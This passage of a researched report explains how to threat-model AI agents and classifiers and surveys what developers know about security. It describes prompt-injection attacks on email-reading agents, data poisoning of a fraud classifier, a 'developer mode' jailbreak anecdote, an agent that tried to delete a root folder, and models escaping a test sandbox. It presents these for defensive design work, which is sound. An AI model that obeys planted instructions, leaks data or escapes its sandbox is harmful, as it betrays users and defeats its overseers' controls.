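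The group therefore divides the assistant into three components and limits what passes between them. The *reader* is a language model that reads one email and has no tools. It can return only an order number and one of six types of request, such as "delivery date" or "other", and ordinary code rejects anything else. The *searcher* is a second model that receives the salesperson's request and the reader's output, searches the files and drafts a reply. It never receives the email. The *sender* is ordinary code that sends a draft only after the salesperson approves it.

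*L3M* (2026) describes an even stricter design for an agent that sorts bug reports. A separate model reads the report and answers one question with "yes", "no" or "unclear". A malicious report can still take over that model, but it can change only which of the three words the main agent receives.

The red-teamer points out that a correctly formatted answer can still be misleading. For example, a customer could email a competitor's order number and learn when the competitor's pumps will arrive. The developers add a check that the order belongs to the customer whose address the email came from. They also exclude saved attachments from the searcher's files, so a salesperson who needs something from an attachment will have to open it.

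Splitting a system into components helps only if they don't pass the attacker's words along. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents and protected each with CaMeL, a version of code-then-execute. A user asked the system to summarize some job applications and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database, and the database agent and the coordinator both safely handled it as data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the planted text as an order and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Such failures were rare on the researchers' benchmark. Only 0.2% of attacks succeeded against individually protected agents, compared with 12.9% against unprotected ones. Adding a separate channel for untrusted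 data reduced the 0.2% to zero.

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, found a similar problem in a simulated accounts office. Each of its five agents obeyed the Rule of Two, but the one that read suppliers' emails could pass text to others that saw private records and could change things at the bank. Alhindi replaced the email agent with a parser, a small program with no language model, which extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The pump company's customers write in their own words, so a model has to read their messages, but its output is just as narrow.

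### What each restriction costs

Separating the components makes the assistant less flexible. If a customer asks whether a pump can handle seawater, the reader can only return "other", and the salesperson has to handle the email. To help the salesperson, the developers let another isolated model write a summary that goes straight to the salesperson's screen and never to the searcher. They strip links from the summary because an attacker could use one to send information out of the company.

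The group prefers a rule from *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), whose system allows a recipient only if the user has named that recipient in the request or confirms the choice. A fixed list of recipients would be simpler to build. The sender could refuse any address outside the customer database, which would stop most outsiders from receiving leaked files. But the sales team could not use the assistant to write to prospective customers. The list also wouldn't protect against someone who had taken over a customer's mailbox, and if the list included colleagues, it wouldn't stop the false request.

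The salary search is easier to prevent. If the searcher uses the salesperson's own permissions, it cannot open the personnel files, and the salesperson loses nothing. This does little about the leak, because the salesperson is allowed to see the prices the attacker wants. Developers can go further and give an agent only the tools its current task requires. Alhindi tested this with GPT-4o-mini on the banking and chat tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated workplaces. Successful attacks fell from 48% to 7%. Without an attack, the agent completed 58% of tasks, compared with 68% when it had every tool, but with only 37 tasks the difference could be chance.

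That is close to the best case, because Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's own solution, while a real developer would have to guess them in advance. Every attack that still succeeded used tools the task needed. In about half of them, an agent with permission to pay a bill paid the attacker instead. Developers therefore need to limit how the agent can use its tools, as the rule about recipients does, as well as which tools it has.

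Human confirmation guards against both the leak and the false request, but only if people pay attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues noted that checking a draft is fairly easy on a computer and much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful reader may miss data hidden in invisible characters, and a tired reader may approve a draft without checking it. The pump company's developers remove invisible characters and show the full text next to the recipient's address. They consider skipping approval for internal mail, but that would let the false request through. Someone will therefore have to approve every message with a click, so the assistant cannot answer customers overnight.

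Xu and colleagues measured how much usefulness several designs lose on AgentDojo. They used 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small enough to have no more than 12 billion parameters:

| Design | How it limits the agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | No added limits | 59.4% | 16.7% |
| Progent | Checks each action against a policy that the model writes | 43.8% | 4.9% |
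| IPIGuard | Follows a plan of tool calls made before reading outside data | 40.1% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT | Checks actions against a planned sequence and a list of allowed values | 35.7% | 1.5% |
| CapLite | Fixes in advance any action that sends or changes something, and takes recipients and amounts from the user | 28.1% | 0% |
| CaMeL | Runs a program written by the model and tracks where each value came from | 24.9% | 0.1% |

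In these tests, the designs that stopped nearly every attack also lost more than half of the useful work. But small models are poor planners, and a missing step in the plan was a common reason CapLite failed. The researchers also counted a task as failed whenever CapLite asked the user to confirm something, because the tests had no user to answer, whereas the pump company's salespeople would be there to respond.

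Results with other models and designs vary widely. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed about 30% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a performance drop of only 8.6 percentage points from its own layer of checks. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared five models and found that the performance loss from their protected system tended to shrink as the models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest.

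Results also depend on the tasks tested. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested GPT-4o agents on more open-ended work, where the next step often depends on what the agent has just read. With the best defence, agents completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo but 53.4% on the new ones. Most of these figures come from small or older models, so the pump company cannot assume its own loss will match any of them and will have to test the design on its own mail. An assistant that only answers questions about delivery dates should lose less than a general-purpose one, though.

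### Acceptance tests and the risk that remains

The developers can write the tests before they choose a model. They replace the reader with a short script that always returns the most harmful answer its format allows, so the result does not depend on whether a particular email manipulates a particular model. Alhindi similarly put a script in full control of an agent. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 attacks when the agent had every tool, but the system blocked 181 of them when the agent had only the tools for the task.

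In the test for the leak, the script returns another customer's order number, and the system must refuse to look it up. In the test for the false request, a second script replaces the searcher and tries to send a message to accounts without approval. In the test for the salary search, a tester logs in as a salesperson and searches for a phrase that appears only in the personnel files. This test fails if the assistant finds the phrase.

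An assistant that did nothing would pass all of these tests. Xu and colleagues found that with DRIFT, no attacks succeeded on four of the models, but those agents completed fewer than 10% of their tasks under attack. The group therefore adds a test of usefulness, using 200 delivery questions from last year's mail. The sales manager decides what share the assistant must answer correctly to be worth having.

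The group then writes down what could still go wrong:

- A malicious email could make the summary on the salesperson's screen false or misleading.
- A salesperson could approve a draft without reading it.
- Someone who has taken over a customer's mailbox could find out when that customer's orders will arrive.
- A salesperson could paste an email into a request, which would take the stranger's words past the reader.

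The sales manager accepts these risks by name, provided the company logs every search and message. OpenAI likewise advises organisations to make agents' actions auditable and to use controls that still work when an agent is mistaken. The record also lists changes that would require another session, such as letting the assistant send mail without approval or giving it access to the calendar.

### A classifier that learns from its customers

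Suppose a payment company, also invented, has a classifier that holds suspicious payments. Customers can tap "this was me" or "this was fraud". The company stores each tap as a label, the supposed right answer for that payment, and trains a new version of the classifier on these labels every month. The classifier can't send mail or open files, so the Rule of Two would not help much, and the design session needs different questions.

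The important trust boundary is the point where a tap becomes a training label. A criminal could open 100 accounts, make small payments to a shop they control and confirm each one as genuine. The next version of the classifier might then approve larger payments to the same shop from stolen cards. A dishonest trader could also report a rival's sales as fraud. *Security and Privacy* describes a similar tactic alleged in 2015, when an antivirus company that collected virus samples online accused a competitor of uploading harmless files as viruses to cause false alarms.

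A method from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, suits this kind of system. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic system into nine components: raw data, the assembly of datasets, the datasets themselves, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the trained model, the algorithm that runs it, and outputs. It lists 78 risks in all, covering each component and the system as a whole, along with possible controls. A team matches its own system to the nine components, then works through the risks that apply. In the payment company's case, the taps are raw data, and the monthly job that turns them into labels is part of assembling the dataset.

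McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to ask what fraction of the training data an attacker could control, and to what extent. This worries the payment company's developers, because anyone can open an account and every tap counts as a label. They decide that a fraud report will still stop a payment immediately, but will become a label only after an investigator has confirmed it. A "this was me" tap will count only after the period for disputing the payment has passed, and a group of linked accounts can contribute only a few labels. The company will also test each new version on past cases that investigators have settled, which customers cannot influence. Because labels must wait for these checks, the classifier will learn about new kinds of fraud some weeks later than it could have.

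The developers turn the misuse case into a test. In a copy of the system, they use 100 fake accounts to confirm payments to one shop as genuine, then retrain the classifier. To pass, it must catch fraud at that shop as often as it did before.

Architectural risk analysis also covers flaws that need no attacker. One of the Berryville risks is a feedback loop, in which a model's output affects the data it later learns from. If the classifier blocks a type of payment, few such payments go through for customers to report, so later training sets may contain hardly any examples. The classifier could then gradually get worse at recognising the frauds it used to stop. A group that thought only about criminals would probably miss this. The Berryville list is less useful for the sales assistant, because it predates today's agents and none of its top ten risks is about giving a model too much power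 to act.

### What a diagram cannot settle

The pump company's group assumed that the model would behave as badly as possible and asked what the rest of the system would let it do. The session could be useful before there was anything to test because the group did not need to predict how the model would respond to a particular email, which nobody can do from a diagram.

Before running the accounts office agents, Alhindi traced every path by which text could pass from one to another, and found one from the suppliers' emails to the agent that could change the suppliers' bank details. Alhindi then planted an instruction in an email and ran the system 40 times. The instruction reached that agent in 23 runs, and in seven of them the agent changed the supplier's account. Nothing happened outside the paths traced in advance. After the parser replaced the email agent, the instruction reached no agent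 in 40 more runs. Alhindi could find the path and choose a way to close it from the diagram alone, but needed the runs to measure how often an attack would succeed.

The pump company needs a prototype to answer questions of this second sort, such as how often the reader will copy an order number correctly and whether salespeople will read the drafts they approve. If most customers' emails turn out to be "other", the design may be secure but hardly worth using. The payment company likewise has to run its test with fake accounts to find out how many false labels it takes to shift the classifier.

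A diagram also shows how the designers intend limits to work. Alhindi recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in the software that was its only connection to the outside. A design session can show that everything else depends on such a connection, but someone still has to attack the finished version. If an agent can create other agents while it runs, the diagram may be out of date soon after the product starts.

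### Threat models drafted by AI

Writing a threat model takes time, and researchers have begun to test whether language models can help. Some of the tests are much narrower than a design session. In an experiment described in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted six named threats into the STRIDE categories. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested eight models in 52 configurations on threats to 5G phone networks. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement was neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling. Stronger models may do better, but sorting named threats is a different task from finding threats in a new design.

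It is hard to measure how well a model or a person finds threats. Researchers have usually compared a draft threat model with an expert's, but the expert may have missed something too. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) proposes checking drafts against deliberately vulnerable applications, so that researchers know some of the right answers beforehand.

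The pump company could still use an AI draft as a second opinion. The group should write its own misuse cases first, just as the students in Tacoma wrote down their answers before running a scanner. It should then accept an AI suggestion only if someone can trace the attack on the diagram. Letting a model write the rules that the system enforces would be riskier. When Xu and colleagues had each agent's own model write its policy for Progent, the policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. CapLite instead uses ordinary code to derive the policy from the tool descriptions.

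## Surveys and interviews: what AI developers know about security

An orange team is worthwhile only if developers lack knowledge that attackers could give them. Researchers have been asking people who build AI systems about this since around 2020, and many do lack it. But the interviews also found two other reasons why developers leave flaws in a design. Some know about an attack but have no time to prevent it, or little to gain by doing so. Others think security is the job of a colleague, a supplier or the user. Training can teach developers about attacks, but it cannot give them more time or settle who is responsible for security.

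### The early studies, 2020 to 2023

Early researchers asked mostly about poisoning, evasion, extraction and similar attacks, which academics call adversarial machine learning. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a Microsoft study, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of these attacks. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their models and wanted guidance. The sample included no startups, and ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity, so those interviewed probably knew more than most.

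Six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more worried about malware and targeted phishing emails, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". That may have been sensible. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a summary of a July 2022 expert workshop, reported that such attacks had still occurred mostly in research settings.

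Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, used an online questionnaire that named four attacks and asked whether people knew them and had done anything to prevent them. Each name came with a short explanation, in case someone knew the attack but not the term. Awareness was fairly low. It rose with years of work in machine learning but not with level of academic education, which suggests that people who knew about the attacks had learned about them at work.

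For *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), Bieringer and colleagues asked practitioners to describe one of their own projects, draw how data moved through it and discuss what could threaten it. The interviewers showed them example attacks only afterwards. Participants often did not clearly distinguish attacks on a model from ordinary security threats. Someone who confuses the two might assume that a password on the training server protects the model from poisoned data.

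*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), by Grosse and colleagues, is the largest of these studies, with 139 practitioners surveyed, compared with 83 in Boenisch's survey and 15 in Bieringer's interviews. Organisations that had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target had more defences in place. A survey taken at one time cannot show which came first, but we would expect this pattern if organisations add defences when they see a reason to.

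Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, looked for the obstacles directly. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing website Upwork and paid each $89 for a 90-minute interview. The interviewers first asked about participants' work without mentioning security, to see whether anyone would bring it up. Almost nobody had tested a model against attacks before release or even considered it, and nobody monitored a running model for attacks.

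Mink and colleagues found that these practitioners learned whatever their projects, employers and compliance rules required, which almost never included attacks on models. Their ignorance of these attacks was therefore partly a result of what companies asked for. The people who built models also had little contact with the security team, the same separation Wright had described in ordinary software. Most of the 21 practitioners worked on forecasts, classifiers and similar systems. The researchers set out to identify which obstacles exist, not to measure how common each one is.

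Kakkad and colleagues, whose student contests are described above, also surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they found at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, but with 12 people and six comparisons, this could easily be chance. A background in machine learning made no clear difference.

### People who build agents

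Many of today's developers never train a model but connect a commercial language model to tools, so they need to understand prompt injection more than poisoning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, interviewed 28 people in China who build and release agents alone or in small teams, outside any company. They found 26 through the social networks Rednote and WeChat and paid each about $50. Only one had a background in security or privacy. The researchers asked each person what security and privacy meant for an agent they had built, what they did about them, and what got in the way. The interviews averaged 40 minutes.

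Only one of the 28 developers brought up prompt injection without being asked about it. That developer compared it to attacks on databases, an analogy that David C of the NCSC considers misleading. Eight recognised that someone could attack an agent with carefully written text, for instance to steal its hidden instructions. One of the eight described a user who posted a comment containing the words "developer mode" and told an animated presenter to meow 100 times. The presenter immediately began meowing.

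Eleven interviewees did not know of attacks such as evasion or model reverse engineering, even when the interviewer named them. Developers who rent a model from a large company can do little to stop others from copying it, so for them this gap matters less than not knowing about prompt injection. When asked about security, many interviewees talked about hallucinations and harmful content. Those are real problems, but developers who have worked hard on them may wrongly feel that they have taken care of security.

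The developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) seem to have known more. All 35 worked at IBM, on different product teams, and had already tried to deal with risks in an agent. Before an hour-long interview, they rated how relevant each risk on a list was to their product. They then ranked five of those risks and, for one, drew a diagram of its causes, its consequences and what their team had done about each. Fourteen were concerned about leaks of personal information or company secrets, and ten about harm to the systems their agents connect to. Security staff had flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which holds everything else on the machine.

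Some of these developers had come up with measures like those in the pump company's design. Nine controlled which data their agents could see or which tools they could call. One of them would not let an agent combine a confidential sales database with a Google search, which is close to Meta's Rule of Two. Another had noticed that rules that exist only in an agent's prompt "are not really constraints", because the agent can break them.

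It is hard to say why the IBM group was better informed. The two groups differed in country, employer and experience, and IBM's developers saw a list of risks before their interviews. Lee and colleagues also recruited only people who had worked on such risks, so their study cannot show how many IBM developers are unaware of the risks. Three of the researchers who analysed the interviews worked for IBM, though they discussed the results with colleagues outside the company.

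Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 practitioners put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's list of security risks for the third year running. Their ranking is a poor guide to what an ordinary developer knows, because people who help compile such a list already take an interest in security.

Developers can also look better informed when the question is broader. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 and surveyed 86 people who build software on models trained by others. Awareness of AI failures was generally high, but failures included biased outputs and data leaks as well as deliberate misuse, so a developer could be well aware of them without having heard of prompt injection. The developers' responses to failures were often inadequate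 in the early stages, when they were preparing a project and choosing a model, which is when an orange team would do most of its work.

### Why developers leave risks alone

The two 2026 interview studies recorded obstacles of all three kinds:

| Obstacle | Independent developers (Zhang and colleagues, 28 people) | IBM developers (Lee and colleagues, 35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 27 did not raise prompt injection themselves; 11 did not know of some other attacks even when asked | 9 had little established practice or expertise to draw on |
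| Lack of time or incentive | 9 put security off until later; 9 were short of time, money or computing power | 22 mentioned the engineering work; 12 a less useful agent; 10 other business priorities; 9 time pressure |
| Someone else's job | 10 shifted responsibility to others | 15 felt limited responsibility for some of the risks |

The IBM figures cover risks of every kind, including slow or inaccurate agents, so they don't measure attitudes to security alone. Still, the evidence that developers lack security knowledge is strongest among the independent developers and in the studies from before 2024. At IBM, cost and divided responsibility came up more often.

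Some of the reluctance at IBM came from an accurate view of the trade-off between security and usefulness. One developer told Lee and colleagues that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is", and Xu and colleagues' measurements of lost usefulness support this. Such a developer needs a manager who will accept a less capable product, or help finding a restriction that reduces usefulness less, rather than another lesson on prompt injection.

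Independent developers put off security for a different reason. Many thought it was unnecessary while a product had few users, and wanted to get the product working first. This is understandable for someone working alone without pay. But by the time a product has more users, the developer has already decided what the agent can read and which tools it can use, and changing those decisions may break features that people rely on.

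Developers were passing responsibility for security to suppliers well before agents became common. One organisation told Siva Kumar and colleagues that it used machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that some participants at an industry meeting in March 2025 said they paid for popular models and left the companies that maintain them to handle vulnerabilities. Another participant disagreed and warned companies that "prompt injection is *your* problem".

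Relying on the supplier is partly reasonable, because only the supplier can retrain the model. But the supplier of the pump company's model cannot know that the assistant can reach personnel files and customers' attachments. Only the assistant's designers can take that access into account. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes other developers who delegate security to the model itself, through vague instructions, and to users who cannot fully judge the risks.

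A developer may understand a flaw but have no power to fix it. One IBM developer's agent depended on another team's tool, and that team's code had introduced a vulnerability. The other team did not consider it a priority, so the developer's own team had to look for a workaround, and more training for the developer would not have helped.

An orange team could do more than a course in such a case, but only if the company gives it some authority. For example, Wright's rule that security staff must approve a design makes the review part of the schedule and gives somebody the job of asking who will fix each flaw. A red-teamer who only attends a meeting can share knowledge, but the developers can still decide they have no time to use it.

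Developers who work alone have no red team to invite. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* argues that they should not have to be experts, and that researchers should provide ready-made protections, such as a sandbox (an isolated environment for running an agent) that a developer can add with a simple command. Several of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed asked for such tools. A good sandbox would limit the damage from an agent that runs malicious code, but the developer would still need to know something about attacks to decide whether the agent should see customers' messages and send mail.

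The three explanations do not account for all of the difficulty at IBM. Thirteen of the 35 developers said that the field was too new to have mature protections, and 17 worried that their existing protections were inconsistent. Many of those protections use a second language model to check the first, and the second can also make mistakes. These developers knew about the risks and were trying to reduce them. They may benefit from learning about designs that put limits in ordinary code, as the pump company did, but teaching cannot give them a reliable check when nobody has invented one.

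### What developers' own accounts can show

Interviews are a good way to learn why an agent has a security flaw. Its developer can explain whether they had never heard of the attack, ran out of time or expected the model's supplier to deal with it, which an outsider who finds the flaw cannot tell. But the counts in an interview study include only the people who mentioned something. Nine IBM developers mentioned time pressure, and some of the other 26 may have been just as busy but talked about something else.

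Developers may also say "we had no time" because it is less embarrassing than "I didn't know", which could make ignorance look rarer than it is. Developers who have never heard of an attack also cannot say that they lacked the time to prevent it. If a course taught them about it, some would probably move from the first row of the table to the second without changing their products.

The interviews may also overstate what independent developers know, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, those who volunteer may be more engaged than the rest. On the other hand, a developer who doesn't mention prompt injection in a 40-minute conversation might think of it while looking at a diagram of the system. The omission is still worrying, because nobody at an ordinary design meeting prompts developers with a list of attacks.

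Awareness of a risk also doesn't reliably predict what developers do. Fifteen of the 28 independent developers acknowledged the risk of data leaks, yet 13 admitted sending users' data to outside services or storing it without encryption. To test knowledge more directly, a researcher could give developers a drawing like the pump company's first design and count the flaws they find. Bieringer and colleagues came closest to this by having people draw their own systems, but the 15 projects were all different, so there was no common set of flaws to look for.

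## Cost models and project records: is it cheaper to fix flaws early?

Some of the developers in the interviews had put off security because they were short of time. A manager who wants them to spend more time on design reviews has to justify the expense, and advocates of early security work often do so by claiming that flaws are cheaper to fix early. According to Wright, a bug may cost $1 to fix if found in the requirements phase, $5 in design, $50 in development, $500 in testing, and millions if an attacker finds it first. By these figures, fixing a flaw that an orange team catches during design costs a hundredth of what it would cost in testing.

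Wright recommends objectively gathered statistics on the slide but gives no source for its dollar amounts. The first four amounts are repair costs, while the last, in the millions, must consist mostly of damage from an attack, such as stolen data and lawsuits. Avoiding either kind of cost could justify an early review. There is much more evidence about repair costs, but all of it comes from ordinary software, where fixing a flaw never requires retraining a model.

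### Where the numbers come from

There is good reason to expect flaws to cost somewhat more to fix later. At the whiteboard, the developer and the attacker fixed the chatbot by changing a drawing. If they had noticed the flaw after launch, the company would have had to build storage for conversations, change both the web page and the server, and test everything again.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "delayed issue effect" for the claim that a defect takes more effort to fix the longer it stays in a system. The paper traces the claim to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who reported it in 1976 and published a famous chart of it in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). The chart drew on large systems from the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. In large projects, the cost of fixing a mistake rose about a hundredfold before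 the customer received the software, while in small projects it rose less steeply.

These were real projects, but the original studies did not publish their individual data points, and in two of them it is unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money. Many programmers also still used punch cards then, so even a small correction could be slow.

When Menzies and colleagues looked for later evidence, nearly every article they found led back to Boehm. They identified only nine sources with data from real projects, including Boehm's original four. Some of the newer ones support the curve. In 1995 the telecoms manufacturer Nortel reported that patching software customers already had cost far more than fixing it in system testing, and a 2004 NASA report on five projects matches Boehm's chart closely. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a series of workshops that in large projects fixing a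 defect after delivery cost 137 or 117 times as much as fixing it early, but they did not provide data that anyone could check.

Another popular set of figures, which many articles credit to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", is even harder to verify. An error supposedly costs 1 unit to fix during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and between 60 and 100 after release. In *Pressman Ratios*, Laurent Bossavit, who investigates poorly supported claims about software, traced these numbers to a textbook by Roger Pressman. Pressman cited 1981 notes for an IBM course on software inspections. The institute was an internal training programme in Los Angeles and did not do research. If any project data ever existed, it dates from 1981 at the latest and could be as old as 1967.

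Hillel Wayne, who teaches software design methods, was blunter in "I ****ing hate Science" (Computer Things, 2021), writing that the IBM study "doesn't exist" and that the chart is, as far as anyone knows, made up. Bossavit's evidence doesn't fully support this, since whoever wrote the course notes may have taken the numbers from real projects. But nobody can now find out which projects or how anyone measured the costs, so a company should not base a budget on them.

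Other figures look more precise than they are. One series puts the cost of fixing an average defect at $139, $455, $977, $7,136 and $14,102 as a project goes on. *The citations game*, which Bossavit wrote as Morendil, calls the idea of such an average absurd. The first four amounts are in a ratio of about 1:3:7:51, and the same ratio appears in a table of nine "studies" in the 2004 NASA report. Menzies and colleagues checked the basis for each entry in that table. They found that this ratio was extrapolated from defect counts in a single project, four other entries were fictitious examples, and one was a pen-and-paper exercise. Only Boehm's book reported costs from real projects.

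The belief has outlasted its evidence partly because it sounds like common sense. Menzies and colleagues asked a small group of professional developers about 11 supposed laws of software engineering. The developers agreed most strongly that mistakes in requirements are cheapest to fix early and most expensive to fix in a finished product. Wilson (2021), in a review also titled *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, admitted to teaching Boehm's curve for over 20 years, then checked four textbooks and found the exponential increase in cost in all of them.

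### A price for security flaws

None of these figures separates security flaws from other defects. In the early 2000s, Kevin Soo Hoo, Andrew Sudbury and Andrew Jaquith tried to estimate the cost of security flaws alone, using a database from the security consultancy @stake. Berinato's *Finally, a Real Return on Security Spending* reported their finding that the average business program had seven significant security bugs, four of which its designers might choose to fix. Fixing those four cost $24,000 during testing and $160,000 after deployment, so the cost ratio (the cost of fixing a defect late divided by the cost of fixing it early) was nearly 7. The return on security spending was 21% at the design stage, 15% at implementation and 12% at testing.

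The database had more than 500 entries from nearly 100 companies, but there was little earlier research on the cost of security bugs. The team therefore assumed that a security bug is no different from any other software bug, which Berinato calls a "critical assumption". This let them use research on software quality, including a 1981 study in which a dollar spent on fixing a bug during design saved $99 later.

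A security flaw could cost more or less to fix than an ordinary bug. A missing signature check is quick to add, but repairing a design flaw can mean rebuilding part of the system, and the repair has to withstand attackers who try to bypass it. A company can leave an ordinary bug until the next release if few customers notice it, but it may not be able to wait once attackers know about a security flaw.

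The team may have calculated the dollar amounts by multiplying four defects by the IBM numbers, rather than adding up what companies had actually paid. An @stake director gave the same amounts in SC Media's *ROI strategies for reducing risk*, which adds that a $1 repair at the design stage costs $60 to $100 once a product has shipped, as on the IBM scale. That scale puts a repair at 15 units during testing and up to 100 after release, and $24,000 and $160,000 are in exactly the same proportion. If each design repair costs $400, the IBM numbers give $6,000 per defect in testing and $40,000 after release, or $24,000 and $160,000 for four defects. The match may be a coincidence.

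Morana's slides for the 2006 Black Hat conference, *Building Security Into The Software Life Cycle*, make it less likely that the match is a coincidence. They give returns of $21,000, $15,000 and $12,000 for every $100,000 spent at the three stages, which are the same three percentages. Morana credits the underlying data to "a study (IBM)". Pressman's textbook, the @stake results and these slides may all depend on the same course notes, so a manager who came across all three might mistake them for independent sources.

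Even at face value, the returns make a weaker case for early work than the cost ratio does, because more of the gain comes from doing security work at all than from doing it early. Morana calculates a return by subtracting a measure's cost from the value of the risk it removes, then dividing the result by the cost. By this calculation, a company that spends $100,000 on security during testing makes a net gain of $12,000, and moving the same work to the design stage adds another $9,000.

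The most useful @stake result for an orange team may be the share of defects that came from design, rather than any cost figure. The consultancy examined 45 e-business applications between February 2000 and July 2001 and found, according to SC Media, that 70% of the security defects originated in the design. Nearly half of all the defects were design flaws that were easy to exploit and could do serious damage. @stake sold security reviews, so it had a reason to emphasise such findings, and its clients' applications may not have been typical. A common rule of thumb puts the share of design flaws at 50%, which would still give a design review many flaws to find.

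### What developers' time logs show

Menzies and colleagues tested the delayed issue effect on the records of 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, mostly in the United States and Mexico. The projects included banking systems, medical devices and engineering tools, and their records covered more than 47,000 defects. All of them used the Team Software Process, in which developers time their own work by the minute and record the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed.

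To estimate the cost of a defect, the researchers took the time spent on a review or test and divided it by the number of defects that it removed. The result therefore includes the work of finding and checking as well as the repair itself. These are the figures for defects that developers introduced during design:

| Phase in which the team removed the defect | Median time (minutes) | Time exceeded by one defect in ten (minutes) |
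|---|---|---|
| Design review (by the author) | 11 | 37 |
| Design inspection (by colleagues) | 8 | 28 |
| Code review | 10 | 40 |
| Code inspection | 9 | 33 |
| Unit test | 11 | 41 |
| Integration test | 17 | 75 |
| System test | 13 | 40 |
| Acceptance test | 14 | 44 |

Fixing a flaw costs about 1.2 times as much in system test as in design review, and about 1.5 times as much in integration test. On Wright's scale, the ratio would be 100. Only one increase in the study was statistically distinct from the rest. Mistakes made during planning took three times as long to fix in unit testing (24 minutes) as in a requirements review (8 minutes).

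This doesn't rule out that flaws take longer to fix when found later. The researchers counted a difference only if it passed a strict significance test and was larger than a small effect, so they could have dismissed a real but modest rise. Mistakes in requirements also took longest to fix in integration testing, at 33 minutes compared with 13 in a requirements review. Jones, in *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, found an upward trend among 7,000 defects from a single safety-critical software project. The time to fix a defect grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases it had survived, so a defect found four phases late would take about twice as long to fix as one found one phase late. Jones dismisses claims of much larger increases as folklore.

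Some older records show a similar pattern. According to Menzies and colleagues, NASA's Johnson Space Center found that certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. For routine defects that a team catches before release, a late-to-early ratio between 1 and 3 fits the available records much better than 100.

The 171 projects have important limits as evidence for orange teams, however, which look for security flaws rather than routine defects. The typical project had six or seven people and finished within about two months, and even Boehm's curve was flatter for small projects. About a quarter of the defects were in documentation, such as a misspelled comment. The researchers did not report security flaws separately, so a few very expensive ones could have been hidden among thousands of quick corrections.

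The projects' way of working may also have kept the effort of late repairs low. Developers who follow the Team Software Process check their designs against a list of their past mistakes, then have colleagues inspect the designs. The teams in the study removed 44% of their defects before coding began. A company that stopped reviewing designs because of this study would be dropping a practice that all the projects used. Two of the four researchers disclosed that they worked for the institute that promotes the method. The researchers doubted that the method alone could eliminate the delayed issue effect, but they did not extend their findings to projects that work differently.

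The records also stop before delivery, when the largest increases are supposed to occur. A developer might fix a released product in 15 minutes, but then every customer has to install the fix. Morana's slides include an estimate, credited to the research firm Gartner, that testing and deploying one patch across 1,000 servers costs $300,000. None of that cost would appear in a developer's time log, and customers would pay much of it.

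Finally, nobody assigned defects at random to early or late repair, so comparing phases can't separate the effect of delay from differences between the defects themselves. Defects that survived until system testing may have been harder to fix than those caught early because they were subtle, or easier because reviewers had already removed the serious ones.

Menzies and colleagues thought that delay might still be expensive for the basic architecture of a large system, such as the design of an aircraft carrier, even if teams can cheaply change the smaller programs within it. Wayne reaches a similar view in Computer Things, using other research. In one analysis, the bugs that took six days or more to fix were problems such as features interfering with each other or poor performance across the whole system. Wayne thinks people can catch these more easily in requirements and models than in code,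 but he describes this sort of conclusion as 30% research and 70% opinion.

The flaws in the pump company's first design were architectural in this sense. Narrowing the assistant's access to files after launch would affect permissions, search, storage and the habits of the sales staff. The cost ratio for such a flaw is probably well above 1.3, but no one seems to have measured it.

Jones points out that early detection isn't free either. People who would happily try a working program may be unwilling to read a requirements document, and some mistakes appear only when the parts of a system run together. An afternoon of a red-teamer's time at the whiteboard also costs the same whether or not they find a flaw.

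### What investment models add

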